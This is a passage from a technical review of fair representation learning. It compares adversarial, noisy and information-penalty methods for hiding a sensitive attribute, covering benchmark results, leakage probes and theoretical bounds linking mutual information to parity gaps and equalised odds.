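The tuning may have favoured some methods. Cerrato and colleagues chose the settings by how well each model predicted y with γ at zero, so they did not tune the adversary to hide c. Hiding c is also easier at high values of γ. At γ = 1 the task loss has no weight, and an encoder could hide c perfectly by giving everyone the same z. The deterministic methods' leakage is therefore more striking, since it persisted even when the task loss had little weight.

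Decisions could look fair while z still revealed c. On COMPAS, the adversarial classifier had the best combination of accuracy and parity among the eight methods, but the automated probe could still recover ethnicity from its representation. This is possible because a decision need not use everything in z. If z contains both c and a number u unrelated to c, a rule that uses only u satisfies parity, even though anyone can read c from z. Cerrato and colleagues add that when c and y are correlated, a weak classifier will make roughly equal decisions across groups because it predicts y badly. A regulator who tested only the decisions could therefore release a representation that another user could exploit.

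They also ran a first test on particle physics data, because how such data arise is much better understood than for census records. They wanted a model to give similar outputs for simulated and real events. As γ rose from 0 to 0.2, the two distributions of outputs became more alike with BinaryMI but less alike with the adversarial classifier.

### Is the adversary or the missing noise to blame?

Three of the four leaky methods in the table had no adversary. The two methods that rely on the discrepancy penalty also have no adversary, but their results differ. The Variational Fair Autoencoder, which has noise, approached chance, while Deep Domain Confusion, which has none, leaked. Noise is not the only difference between them, because the autoencoder also has a conditional decoder. In this evidence, leakage differs more clearly between deterministic codes and noisy or quantised ones than between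 adversarial and non-adversarial training.

Moyer and colleagues' experiment on the Adult dataset has the same confound. Their encoder was noisy, while the adversarial encoder, which leaked gender, was deterministic, so the lack of noise may explain part of the difference in leakage.

But noise alone is not enough, since the Variational Fair Autoencoder adds noise and still leaked almost as much as the adversarial encoder in that experiment. Unless the penalty on leakage is strong enough, an encoder can learn to make the noise so small that people's representations hardly overlap. Noise is not always necessary in practice either, as Obliviator has none and brought the accuracy of a range of probes close to the majority rate.

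None of the eight methods combined an adversary with noise, but Song and colleagues' method does. Gupta and colleagues included it in their comparison on Adult, where it matched their own method at small parity gaps, whereas MaxEnt-ARL and Adversarial Forgetting never reached small gaps. Song and colleagues' method was not fully reliable, since a network with two hidden layers produced larger gaps from some of its representations than other classifiers did. To isolate the adversary's effect, an experiment would have to train the same noisy encoder once against an adversary and once with the information penalty, then apply the same probes to both.

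## Which methods give the better trade-off in comparisons

An encoder can always shrink the parity gap by discarding information, so comparing methods requires looking at accuracy as well as the gap. Researchers therefore often train each method many times with different penalty weights. They then freeze each trained encoder, fit an ordinary classifier to z, and plot the classifier's accuracy against its parity gap. A better method has higher accuracy at each gap.

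### Summarising a curve by its area

Two methods' curves may cross, so Gupta and colleagues summarise each curve by an area, which they calculate in four steps:

1. Discard every version whose parity gap is larger than the gap in the true labels.
2. Discard every version that another version beats on both accuracy and parity gap.
3. Draw a bar from each remaining gap to the next. Its height is the accuracy of the version with the smaller gap, minus the accuracy of always guessing the majority.
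4. Add up the bars and divide by the area for a perfect predictor that changes as few decisions as possible to meet each gap.

Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and 35% of one and 15% of the other have y = 1. The gap in the labels is 0.20, and always guessing y = 0 is right 75% of the time. Four versions of an encoder give these results:

| Version | Parity gap | Accuracy | Counts towards the area? |
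|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 80% | Yes |
| B | 0.10 | 83% | Yes |
| C | 0.12 | 82% | No, B is better on both measures |
| D | 0.25 | 85% | No, the gap is above 0.20 |

If the last bar extends to 0.20, the total area of the bars is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.0105. Dividing this by the perfect predictor's area, 0.04, gives the method a score of 0.26. A method with 85% accuracy at every gap, including zero, would score only 0.5, so a score of 0.3 is better than it looks.

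A method gets a larger area by covering the whole range of gaps, but a regulator with a fixed limit needs only part of that range. Version B alone would have an area of 0.20, and so would a single version with a gap of 0.04 and an accuracy of 80%, but only the second would meet a limit of 0.05.

Reporting a single version of a method loses even more information, because readers can't tell whether the method is unable to reach a small parity gap or its penalty was just too weak. *FairContrast* (2025) lists one accuracy and one parity gap per dataset for Adversarial Forgetting, such as 81.7% and 0.573 on Heritage Health. Gupta and colleagues trained 90 versions of the same method, and some reached low gaps on that dataset, though with poor accuracy.

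### Six methods on Adult and Heritage Health

Gupta and colleagues compared six methods on Adult, with gender as c, and on Heritage Health. In the health data, y is an index of a patient's chance of surviving ten years, and c is one of nine age bands. With more than two groups, the parity gap is the largest difference between any two of them. Every method produced an eight-dimensional z and used networks with one hidden layer. For each encoder, they standardised z, trained the final classifier five times, and recorded its average accuracy and largest gap. The table gives the resulting areas, where higher is better:

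| Method | Adversary | Noisy encoder | Settings tried | Adult | Heritage Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | No | Yes | About 30 | 0.307 | 0.319 |
| Song and colleagues (MIFR) | Yes | Yes | 30 | 0.251 | 0.202 |
| Moyer and colleagues | No | Yes | About 60 | 0.182 | 0.191 |
| LAFTR | Yes | No | 10 | 0.155 | Not applicable |
| MaxEnt-ARL | Yes | No | 10 | 0.144 | 0 |
| Adversarial Forgetting | Yes | No | 90 | 0.087 | 0.156 |

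LAFTR has no score on Heritage Health because it requires a binary c. MaxEnt-ARL scored zero there because it never reached a low enough gap.

The contrastive method of Gupta and colleagues clearly performs best on both datasets, but adversarial and non-adversarial methods are mixed in the rest of the ranking. Song and colleagues' method, MIFR, uses an adversary and still beats the purely variational method of Moyer and colleagues, even though MIFR did not use the labels y and Moyer and colleagues' encoder used them in training. The three lowest scores on Adult belong to adversarial methods, but their encoders are also deterministic, so the lack of noise may explain the low scores as much as the adversary does.

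MIFR nearly matched the best method on Adult at small gaps but could not reach high accuracy when larger gaps were allowed. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to its loose upper bound on I(z;c). Training without labels may also have contributed.

They repeated the evaluation with other final classifiers. On Adult the areas were:

| Method | Logistic regression | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers | Random forest |
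|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 0.309 | 0.307 | 0.246 | 0.303 |
| MIFR | 0.221 | 0.251 | 0.189 | 0.231 |
| Moyer and colleagues | 0.192 | 0.182 | 0.105 | 0.166 |
| LAFTR | 0.235 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.089 |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 0.180 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.110 |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 0.092 | 0.087 | 0.070 | 0.025 |

LAFTR ranks second with logistic regression but fifth with a random forest. Some of its representations led to fair decisions only when the user chose a simple classifier. Song and colleagues had found LAFTR and their own method comparable, but they used a different kind of classifier for each method.

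MIFR beats Moyer and colleagues' method with every classifier on Adult. On Heritage Health the two are practically tied, differing by at most 0.012, and which one leads depends on the classifier.

### Meeting a fixed limit on new people

Luo and colleagues compared methods by whether they kept the parity gap below fixed limits. For each limit, they chose the settings with the highest AUC among those that met it on validation data. They then counted how often the gap exceeded the limit on test data.

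This changed the ranking. The contrastive method of Gupta and colleagues, which had clearly ranked first by area, often exceeded the limit, as did LAFTR and MIFR. Moyer and colleagues' penalty usually stayed within the limit on Adult and Heritage Health, but exceeded it more often when the final classifier had to predict c itself. The penalty also tended to have a lower AUC than FRG, the adversarial method of Luo and colleagues.

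The selection rule may explain part of this reversal. Choosing the most accurate settings that pass on validation data tends to select models with a gap just below the limit. If a model's true gap equals the limit, sampling error will put it over the limit on about half of all test sets. A method with an unnecessarily strong penalty would pass more often but be somewhat less accurate, which fits the results for Moyer and colleagues' method. FRG has a safety margin built into its training and a final test on held-back data, while the other methods had neither.

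The area measure has the opposite weakness. Gupta and colleagues selected the best versions by their test results, so the points on each curve are partly due to luck. Someone who had to choose a version before seeing the test data would do somewhat worse.

Luo and colleagues also tested the encoders on a new task, predicting age on Heritage Health with gender as c. No method had age labels in training. Most of the encoders trained with labels for the original task had the lowest AUC. A ranking based on one task therefore may not hold when a data producer's users want to predict something else.

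### Penalties on the prediction

A penalty can act on the representation z or only on the prediction ŷ. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, short for Fair Fairness Benchmark, mostly tested penalties on the prediction. They ran 45,079 experiments on 14 tabular and image datasets, with some further tests on text, and used the same preprocessing and training schedule throughout. They compared these methods with an ordinary classifier:

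| Method | What it penalises | Where the penalty acts |
|---|---|---|
| DiffDP | A smooth version of the parity gap | Prediction |
| PRemover | Mutual information with c | Prediction |
| HSIC | Kernel dependence on c | Prediction |
| AdvDebias | Success of an adversary | Prediction |
| LAFTR | Success of an adversary | Representation |

HSIC had the best trade-off overall. It was strongest on tabular data, where it reduced the fairness gap with little loss of accuracy, and weaker on images. AdvDebias showed no consistent relationship between accuracy and fairness. A larger penalty weight reliably gave fairer decisions for most of the other methods, but not for AdvDebias.

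HSIC's lead is evidence about how to train a single fair classifier, not about which representation to release. In Cerrato and colleagues' study, methods led to about equally fair decisions even though their representations leaked very different amounts of information about the sensitive attribute. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) scored methods by the fairness of the representation z itself and found that, on Adult and a crime dataset, a penalty on z gave better trade-offs than two methods that regularise a predictor.

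Han and colleagues attribute the scattered results to the instability of adversarial debiasing. But LAFTR also trains an adversary, and its fairness was the most stable of all the methods during training. The scatter may therefore come from the particular adversary used in adversarial debiasing, which receives only the prediction. The benchmark trained it by gradient reversal instead of the gradient projection in Zhang and colleagues' version. Training also lasted only 150 steps, which may be too few for an adversary to adapt as the network changes.

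### Images

Adversarial removal has done well on photographs. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained networks to recognise objects in the COCO photo collection and activities in the imSitu collection, using only pictures of people. For each network, they trained an attacker to predict the person's gender from the network's outputs, with equal numbers of men and women so that guessing would be right half the time.

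Some of this leakage is unavoidable, because the true labels also reveal gender. In COCO, for example, pictures with plates show more women than men. Wang and colleagues therefore added random errors to the true labels until they were as inaccurate as the network's predictions, and measured how well an attacker could predict gender from them. They define bias amplification as the network's leakage beyond this baseline. In the table, F1 is a score out of 100 that accounts for both missed and falsely reported labels.

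| Training | COCO: attacker accuracy | COCO: amplification (points) | COCO: F1 | imSitu: attacker accuracy | imSitu: amplification (points) | imSitu: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.5% | 9.9 | 53.8 | 76.9% | 20.5 | 40.1 |
| People blacked out | 64.0% | 5.3 | 41.8 | 63.1% | 10.1 | 22.8 |
| Data balanced by gender | 63.2% | 10.4 | 42.9 | 74.8% | 21.6 | 33.9 |
| Adversary | 64.9% | 4.6 | 52.5 | 62.7% | 6.6 | 37.9 |
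| Balanced data and adversary | 54.9% | 2.5 | 39.0 | 57.5% | 4.6 | 30.4 |

The adversary, applied to the network's last convolutional layer, reduced amplification by 54% on COCO and 68% on imSitu, while F1 fell by only 1.2 and 2.3 points. Blacking out people reduced leakage by a similar amount but also hid many of the objects and poses that the network had to recognise. Balancing the data so that each label appeared equally often with men and women did not reduce amplification. Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled details are responsible. For example, a network may use children as a cue for cooking if they often appear in pictures of it, and children appear more often with women than with men.

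They trained the adversary before it began to influence the network and gave it equal numbers of men and women in every batch, which may have helped. They compared adversarial training with blurring, blacking out, added noise, rebalancing and an earlier debiasing algorithm, which keeps predictions similar to the training data and did not reduce amplification. None of these methods penalised mutual information, so the experiment cannot show whether such a penalty would have done better. The attacker also received only the outputs, and the layer the adversary was protecting could reveal more. Varying the attacker's size and training data changed its accuracy by only about two points, but they checked this on the ordinary network, not on the adversarially trained one. In the image transmission experiments described earlier, a stronger probe removed almost all of MaxEnt-ARL's apparent advantage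 on celebrity photographs.

A more recent comparison favours a direct penalty. Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, aims for equalised odds by penalising an estimate of I(ŷ;c|y), computed by averaging the predicted probabilities within each combination of label and group. One adversarial method in the comparison predicts c from a hidden layer. Another, adapted from FR-Train, predicts c from the prediction and the true label.

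On CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs, the task was to predict whether a person was smiling, with gender as the sensitive attribute c. The direct penalty brought the conditional information close to zero and kept accuracy high. Several other methods lost accuracy abruptly, or began to leak more again as their penalty grew. But when Xu converted the predicted probabilities into yes-or-no decisions, several methods looked about equally fair.

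The setup of the comparison favours the direct penalty. The method minimises an estimate of the same quantity that Xu uses to score every method. The adversary on the hidden layer is meant to hide c altogether, which corresponds to parity, so the version adapted from FR-Train is the fairer comparison. The direct method also rescales its penalty's gradient to match that of the task loss, while the adversarial methods do not. Without this rescaling, the direct penalty gave a less smooth and less reliable curve.

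The two image studies do not contradict each other. Wang and colleagues let the adversary change the image network, whereas Xu gave every method the same 512 fixed numbers for each photograph. The studies also compared different sets of methods and measured leakage differently.

The methods were closer in Xu's tests on tabular data. On Adult, a method that gives more weight to groups with high losses did slightly better on probabilities, and the direct penalty did slightly better on decisions. On COMPAS, an adaptation of Kang and colleagues' method did best on decisions, narrowly ahead of the direct penalty and the hidden-layer adversary. Xu also tested a dataset with 20 occupations and nine racial groups, where the direct penalty again had the smoother curve. But the main version of this dataset has only 2,576 people. With five-fold cross-validation, each test set averages fewer than three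 people per combination of occupation and group, which is too few to measure the leakage precisely.

### How far to trust the rankings

In most of these comparisons, the researchers ran both their own method and its rivals, and their own did best or nearly best. Gupta and colleagues used the original code for LAFTR and MIFR but wrote their own versions of the other three rivals. Greg Ver Steeg, a co-author, had also helped develop Moyer and colleagues' method and Adversarial Forgetting, so the team is less likely to have basically misunderstood these two. Han and colleagues had no method of their own in the benchmark, which makes HSIC's lead more credible.

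The methods were also tuned over different numbers of settings. More settings can only increase the area, because step 2 discards the bad ones. LAFTR and MaxEnt-ARL had ten settings each, while the winner had 30. If the true curve were a straight line starting at the majority rate and the settings were evenly spaced along it, ten settings would lose 10% of the area and 30 would lose about 3%. That difference is far too small to explain why LAFTR scored half as much as the winner, but ten settings clustered at one end of the curve could lose much more. Adversarial Forgetting had the most settings and still came last on Adult, so its low score there is unlikely to be due to too few settings.

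Gupta and colleagues also tried five values of an extra weight for their own method in initial experiments. For Moyer and colleagues' method, they had to guess a suitable range of settings, because Moyer and colleagues had aimed at invariance and recommended no settings for a trade-off. They gave that method an eight-dimensional z, although Moyer and colleagues had used 30 dimensions. The five runs per encoder retrained only the final classifier, so the areas do not reflect how much a method varies when the encoder is retrained.

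Results can vary widely between training runs. Han and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers ten times with different data splits and starting weights. On Adult, the parity gap between men and women averaged 16.7 points, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The gap between racial groups on COMPAS averaged 16.8 points with a standard deviation of 3.5, and the gap between age groups on German averaged 12.2 with a standard deviation of 6.0. A single run on German could easily make an ordinary classifier look fair, and Han and colleagues do not recommend the dataset for testing fairness methods.

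Figures from different papers are even harder to compare. Han and colleagues found that the accuracy reported in earlier papers differed by up to 17 points on Adult and up to 9 points on German. Some of this variation comes from the methods themselves, and some from differences in preprocessing and data splits.

The choice of datasets also limits what can be concluded from the rankings. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) calls Adult the most fundamental benchmark in fairness and notes that almost all methods use it. Adult has about a dozen columns, so a conditional decoder can model x easily, and an adversary's main practical advantage, not having to model x, hardly matters. The 2026 erasure results for language models come from much more complex data, but the closest comparison there, between Obliviator and the conditional autoencoder, doesn't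 include an adversary.

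## Whether removing the attribute makes decisions fair, and what it costs

Experiments can measure the parity gap only for the classifiers researchers try. A limit on the mutual information I(z;c) limits the gap for any decision rule built on z, because it restricts how much the distribution of z can differ between groups.

### A limit on information limits every parity gap

Let q₁(z) and q₀(z) be the distributions of z in the two groups. Their total variation distance is

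T = ½ Σ |q₁(z) − q₀(z)|

with an integral in place of the sum when z is continuous. T is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all.

A decision rule accepts each z with some probability r(z) between 0 and 1, so its parity gap is

|Σ r(z) [q₁(z) − q₀(z)]|

The positive differences in this sum add up to T and the negative ones to −T. The gap is therefore largest when the rule accepts exactly those z that are more common in group 1, and it then equals T.

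Mutual information limits T in turn. With π = P(c=1), it is the average divergence of the groups' distributions from the population's distribution q:

I(z;c) = π KL[q₁ ‖ q] + (1−π) KL[q₀ ‖ q]

By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence in nats is at least twice the squared total variation distance. Because q is a mixture of the two groups, q₁ lies at a distance of (1−π)T from it and q₀ at a distance of πT. Substituting these distances gives I(z;c) ≥ 2π(1−π)T², and therefore

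parity gap ≤ T ≤ √( I(z;c) / (2π(1−π)) )

For groups of equal size, the limit is √(2 I(z;c)).

Gupta and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind with a sharper version of Pinsker's inequality. For any decision based on z with a parity gap of d,

I(z;c) ≥ (1−π) f(πd) + π f((1−π)d)

where f(V) is the larger of ln((2+V)/(2−V)) − 2V/(2+V) and V²/2 + V⁴/36 + V⁶/288. Their proof measures the distance between the groups by V = Σ |q₁(z) − q₀(z)|, which is 2T, and uses only the fact that d is at most V. Since d is in fact at most V/2, the theorem is valid but loose, and it would remain true with 2d in place of d. For equal groups and 0.005 nats of information, the printed version permits a gap of 20 points and the corrected one a gap of 10. Above 0.127 nats, the printed version rules out nothing.

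Gupta and colleagues describe their result as the first proof that limiting I(z;c) limits the parity gap. McNamara and colleagues had already proved an upper bound on the gap in 2017, but when the groups differ in size, that bound stays above zero even if z is independent of c. On the Adult dataset, where 67% of people are men, it never falls below 0.51. Gupta and colleagues' bound is zero when z is independent of c.

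### How little information a large gap needs

For equal groups there is an exact answer. The best guess of c from z is right with probability (1+T)/2. Among all representations with that success rate, the least informative one leaves the guesser equally uncertain at every z. A parity gap of d is therefore possible only if

I(z;c) ≥ ln 2 − h((1+d)/2)

where h is the binary entropy in nats.

| Parity gap | Least information needed (nats) | Share of the attribute's entropy |
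|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.0013 | 0.2% |
| 10 points | 0.0050 | 0.7% |
| 20 points | 0.0201 | 2.9% |
| 50 points | 0.131 | 19% |

The two-group bank example from the opening section reaches these minimum values. To rule out a 10-point gap, a regulator must therefore show that z reveals less than 1% of the attribute's entropy. A limit of 0.05 bits permits a gap of 26 points. If one group makes up only 5% of people, about 0.001 nats is enough for a 10-point gap.

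The theorem also extends to more than two groups, but the bound is weak and depends on the smallest group's share of the population. With nine age bands of equal size, it rules out a 10-point gap between two bands only if I(z;c) is below 0.00006 nats. Applying the two-group bound to each pair of bands rules out the same gap whenever I(z;c) is below 0.0011 nats, because I(z;c) is at least the pair's share of the population times the information within the pair.

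### A certificate from a decision tree

Nobody can measure the information in a vector of 30 real numbers to within 0.005 nats from a few thousand records. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by restricting z to a small number of values. Its encoder is a decision tree, which applies a series of tests to each record and assigns the same z to everyone who reaches the same leaf. In one of the paper's trees, a leaf contains people over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and an occupation in management, business or science.

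The tree chooses its questions to minimise

(1−γ) G_y + γ (0.5 − G_c)

where G = 2p(1−p) and p is the share of people in a leaf with y = 1 or c = 1. G is largest, at 0.5, when the leaf is evenly split. The tree therefore looks for leaves where people have similar labels but come from both groups, and γ sets the balance between these aims.

With so few values of z, counting is enough to find the best possible adversary. In each leaf, it guesses the group that is more likely to land there. Its average accuracy over the two groups is (1+T)/2, which gives T. To allow for sampling error, Jovanović and colleagues work in three steps:

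1. They use the training data to limit the error in the groups' shares of the population.
2. They use separate validation data to compute an upper confidence limit on the adversary's accuracy in each leaf.
3. They use test data to compute an upper limit on the average over all leaves.

The permitted chances of error in the three steps add up to 5%, so we can be 95% confident that no classifier that uses z can have a parity gap above the final limit.

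A more detailed representation gets a weaker guarantee from the same data. Suppose a tree sorts two equal groups into ten leaves of 1,000 people each. Group 1 makes up 55% of the people in each of five leaves and 45% in each of the other five, so the measured T is 0.10. If the second step gets 4 of the 5 percentage points of permitted error, its confidence limits alone raise the certificate to about 0.19. With 100,000 people in each leaf, the certificate would be 0.11. If the original 10,000 people were spread over 100 leaves, it would be about 0.44.

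On Heritage Health, with age as c, a classifier trained on one encoder's z had 79.3% accuracy and a parity gap of 26.2 points. The encoder's certificate was 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 more classifiers on the same z, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had parity gaps below the certificate. Across their main experiments, the best accuracy with a tree encoder was at most 1.5 points lower than with the original data.

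The certificates were often much weaker when users predicted something new. In tests on five groups of medical conditions, Jovanović and colleagues selected the most accurate encoder with a measured gap of at most 5 points, and the certificates ranged from 12 to 57 points. A certificate can be this far above the measured gap without necessarily being loose, because another user might exploit information that the tested classifier ignored. The trees were still competitive in accuracy. They met the 5-point limit on all five tasks, while the contrastive method of Gupta and colleagues met it on four and was never more accurate than the trees.

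The tree certificate, unlike the method of Luo and colleagues, does not have to assume that a trained adversary is the best possible. Both methods assume that the people in the data come from the same population as those whose data the encoder will later process.

### The price of parity when base rates differ

A group's base rate is the share of its members with y = 1. When base rates differ, y depends on c, so a z that is independent of c cannot determine y. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, calculate the resulting error.

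Let e₀ and e₁ be a classifier's error rates in the two groups. Within a group, the share of favourable decisions can differ from the base rate only because of errors, so the difference is at most that group's error rate. Going from one base rate to the other therefore takes at most e₀, plus the parity gap d, plus e₁. If b is the difference between the base rates,

e₀ + e₁ ≥ b − d

In Adult, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes, a difference b of 0.197. For every method with exact parity, with or without an adversary, the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 19.7%, so at least one of them must be 9.85% or higher.

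Overall accuracy can hide which group the extra errors affect. Predicting a high income for 31.0% of women, the same rate as for men, achieves parity on Adult with the fewest errors. Even with perfect information, this misclassifies 19.7% of women and no men. Since women make up a third of the data, the overall error is only 6.4%.

Zhao and Gordon also trained a network on Adult with an adversary on its last hidden layer, at four penalty weights:

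| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of the groups' errors | Difference between the groups' errors | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.115 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.116 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.106 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.112 | 0.028 |

Reducing the gap from 18.9 points to 3.2 added less than one point to the overall error. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 then added 3.5 points of error and narrowed the gap by only another 0.4. The theorem doesn't explain this pattern, because the ordinary network's errors already added up to 0.275, above the 0.197 that parity requires. The network could evidently approach parity mostly by changing which examples it got wrong, with few additional errors. A more accurate classifier would have less room to do this.

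*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that a perfect predictor satisfies accuracy parity, which requires only that both groups have the same error rate. Zhao and Gordon prove that invariant representations can help achieve it. The difference between the groups' error rates is at most the sum of the noise in the labels, the distance T, and the disagreement between the best decision rules for the two groups. But this sum can never be smaller than b. If the labels had no noise, z were independent of c and both groups had the same best rule, their base rates would be equal. On Adult, the upper bound is therefore at least 19.7 points, while the ordinary network's difference was only 11.5.

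### How much perfect erasure can keep

A data producer who does not know the future task may want z to keep as much of the record as possible. If z is independent of c, the information it keeps about x cannot exceed H(x|c), as shown in the discussion of the direct penalty. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies when an encoder can reach this limit. It assumes x has finitely many possible values and no value occurs in more than one group, so each record reveals its group.

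The easy case is when the groups' distributions are permutations of each other, meaning they assign the same probabilities to different records. The encoder then gives the same code to records with matching probabilities. For example, if each group has two equally common records, the encoder maps one from each group to z = 1 and the other two to z = 2.

When the distributions are not permutations of each other, the paper states that the maximum is out of reach. That is true for deterministic encoders, but a random encoder can still reach it. In this example the groups are equal in size:

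| Record | Group | Probability within the group | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.50 | 2 or 3, with equal probability |
| x₃ | 1 | 0.75 | 1 with probability ⅔, otherwise 2 |
| x₄ | 1 | 0.25 | 3 |

In both groups the codes 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, so z reveals nothing about c. Anyone who knows both z and c can recover the record exactly. This encoder keeps 0.906 bits, which equals H(x|c). The paper's method for such cases chooses a shared distribution of codes and then matches each group to it as closely as possible. It may therefore lose more information than necessary.

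z may keep the maximum information about x and still not be useful, because mutual information doesn't depend on which records share a code. Suppose each group has one kind of good credit risk and one kind of bad risk, all equally common. If the encoder gives the good risks in both groups one code and the bad risks another, a bank can predict repayment perfectly from z. If it instead pairs the good risks of each group with the bad risks of the other, z holds just as much information about x, but a bank without access to c can only guess.

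On artificial data whose groups had matching distributions, the paper's encoder kept the maximum possible content with no measured leakage. The linear methods kept much of the content but leaked the attribute, while two of the nonlinear methods lost most of the content in hiding it. The encoder also leaked less than five other methods when removing gender from word vectors and religion from text embeddings of online comments. In those tests, though, it had to estimate the groups' distributions from samples, so the guarantee of perfect erasure did not strictly apply.

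### Is parity the right goal?

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that parity does not ensure fairness. A bank can satisfy it by accepting the same share of applicants from two groups, even if it chooses qualified applicants from one and unqualified applicants from the other. This can happen without ill intent if the bank has little data on one group. They also object that parity rules out the perfect predictor whenever base rates differ, although predictions that match the actual outcomes can hardly be discriminatory.

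The argument about the perfect predictor is convincing if y records whether people repaid their loans. But if y records whom a company hired in the past, a perfect predictor will repeat any discrimination in those decisions.

Gupta and colleagues accept both criticisms but reply that their method weakens them. With a better trade-off, parity requires giving up less accuracy, and a user who cannot tell the groups apart cannot choose carefully from one group and at random from the other. They also concede that parity isn't always fair, since making up for past discrimination may require deliberately treating groups unequally.

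Their argument about unequal standards covers unfairness introduced by the user of the representation, but not by the encoder. Suppose half of each group is qualified. For group 1, the encoder outputs z = 1 for qualified people and z = 0 for the rest. For group 0, it chooses z at random, with equal probability of 0 and 1. Then z is independent of c, and a bank that accepts everyone with z = 1 satisfies parity. But it accepts all the qualified people in group 1 and only half of those in group 0. An encoder trained on few records from group 0 could produce something similar by accident. Better trade-offs also cannot reduce the error below the minimum that Zhao and Gordon proved.

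### Equalised odds and conditional information

The coin-tossing encoder violates equalised odds, and conditional mutual information detects this. Although I(z;c) is zero, I(z;c|y) is 0.311 bits, because among qualified people z = 1 is evidence of belonging to group 1. The data processing inequality also holds among people with the same label, so

I(ŷ;c|y) ≤ I(z;c|y)

for every decision ŷ based on z. If the right-hand side is zero, every such decision satisfies equalised odds.

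As Hardt and colleagues emphasise, a perfect predictor satisfies equalised odds whatever the base rates. On Adult, a z that contained only the true income label y would have I(z;c|y) = 0, but would still carry 0.037 bits about gender, c, and produce a parity gap of 19.7 points. Penalising I(z;c) rather than I(z;c|y) would therefore count against this z even though it contains only the correct label.

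A data producer generally cannot aim for both criteria. Under equalised odds, the acceptance rate in a group is

P(ŷ=1|c) = P(ŷ=1|y=1) P(y=1|c) + P(ŷ=1|y=0) P(y=0|c)

If the base rates differ, a classifier that satisfies equalised odds can give favourable predictions at the same rate in both groups only when P(ŷ=1|y=1) = P(ŷ=1|y=0), which makes its decisions independent of y. Equalised odds also conflicts with predictive parity, which requires favourable predictions to be equally reliable in both groups. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* cites Chouldechova's 2017 proof that an imperfect deterministic classifier cannot satisfy both when base rates differ.

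To enforce equalised odds, a data producer has to know which task users will perform, because I(z;c|y) depends on the label y. A representation that satisfies equalised odds for loan repayment may violate it for employment. A z that is independent of c, however, gives parity on every task.

Hardt and colleagues also show that no criterion based only on y, c and the prediction can identify the cause of a difference between groups. They construct two situations with the same joint distribution. In one, the most accurate score for predicting repayment combines a person's financial record with direct information about their group. In the other, the most accurate score is the person's wealth, which affects repayment and differs between the groups. Only the first looks like profiling, but both scores violate equalised odds by the same amount. Correcting the wealth score means adjusting it according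 to group membership. A penalty on I(z;c|y) has the same limitation.

### The frontier between equalised odds and accuracy

Xu measures a decision's utility by its predictive information, u = I(ŷ;y), and its unfairness by its violation of equalised odds (also called separation), v = I(ŷ;c|y). Xu's frontier gives the highest possible u for each limit on v.

The frontier becomes concave if decision-makers may choose between predictors at random and reveal which one they used. Take one predictor with v = 0 and u = 0.05, and another with v = 0.04 and u = 0.15. Using each for half of the decisions gives v = 0.02 and u = 0.10, so the frontier cannot fall below the straight line between them. Xu proves that mixing just two predictors can get arbitrarily close to any point on the frontier. Because the frontier is concave, the last step to exact equalised odds loses at least as much utility as any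 earlier reduction in v of the same size.

Some loss of utility is unavoidable if the rest of the record is independent of c among people with the same label y, and every combination of label and group is possible. The best predictor that satisfies equalised odds is then no better than the best predictor that ignores c, and any predictor that does better must have v above zero. Without these conditions, there may be no trade-off. For instance, if y and c are identical, the perfect predictor satisfies equalised odds.

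The experiments on Adult fit this result. A network without access to gender had a violation near zero, while a network that received gender had higher utility but a clearly positive violation. These results do not show that the conditions hold on Adult, because a prediction can be nearly independent of gender within each income class even if the record is not.

The shape of the frontier varied between datasets. On a bank marketing dataset, with marital status as c, allowing a very small violation preserved almost all the utility, but removing that last violation reduced utility substantially. On Adult and COMPAS, utility declined gradually as the violation fell to zero.

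Xu's estimate of v comes from counts and tends to be too high in small samples, which is safer for a regulator than being too low. When the label, decision and attribute are all binary, the average error is about 1/B nats for B records. In a batch of 128 that is 0.008 nats, more than the information needed for a 10-point parity gap. The formula applies to yes-or-no decisions, so it is only a guide during training, which uses averaged probabilities.

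The hidden-layer adversary in Xu's comparison is trained for parity, not equalised odds. On the bank data, it reduced utility even when the violation was still close to that of an ordinary network. On COMPAS, it matched or slightly exceeded the direct penalty at moderate violations, but near zero violation its utility collapsed and the violation sometimes rose again. The parity target may explain part of this, since parity and equalised odds conflict when base rates differ. But the version adapted from FR-Train, whose adversary receives y, also became unstable near zero on COMPAS, so the target cannot explain all of the trouble, and some of it probably comes from the adversarial training itself.
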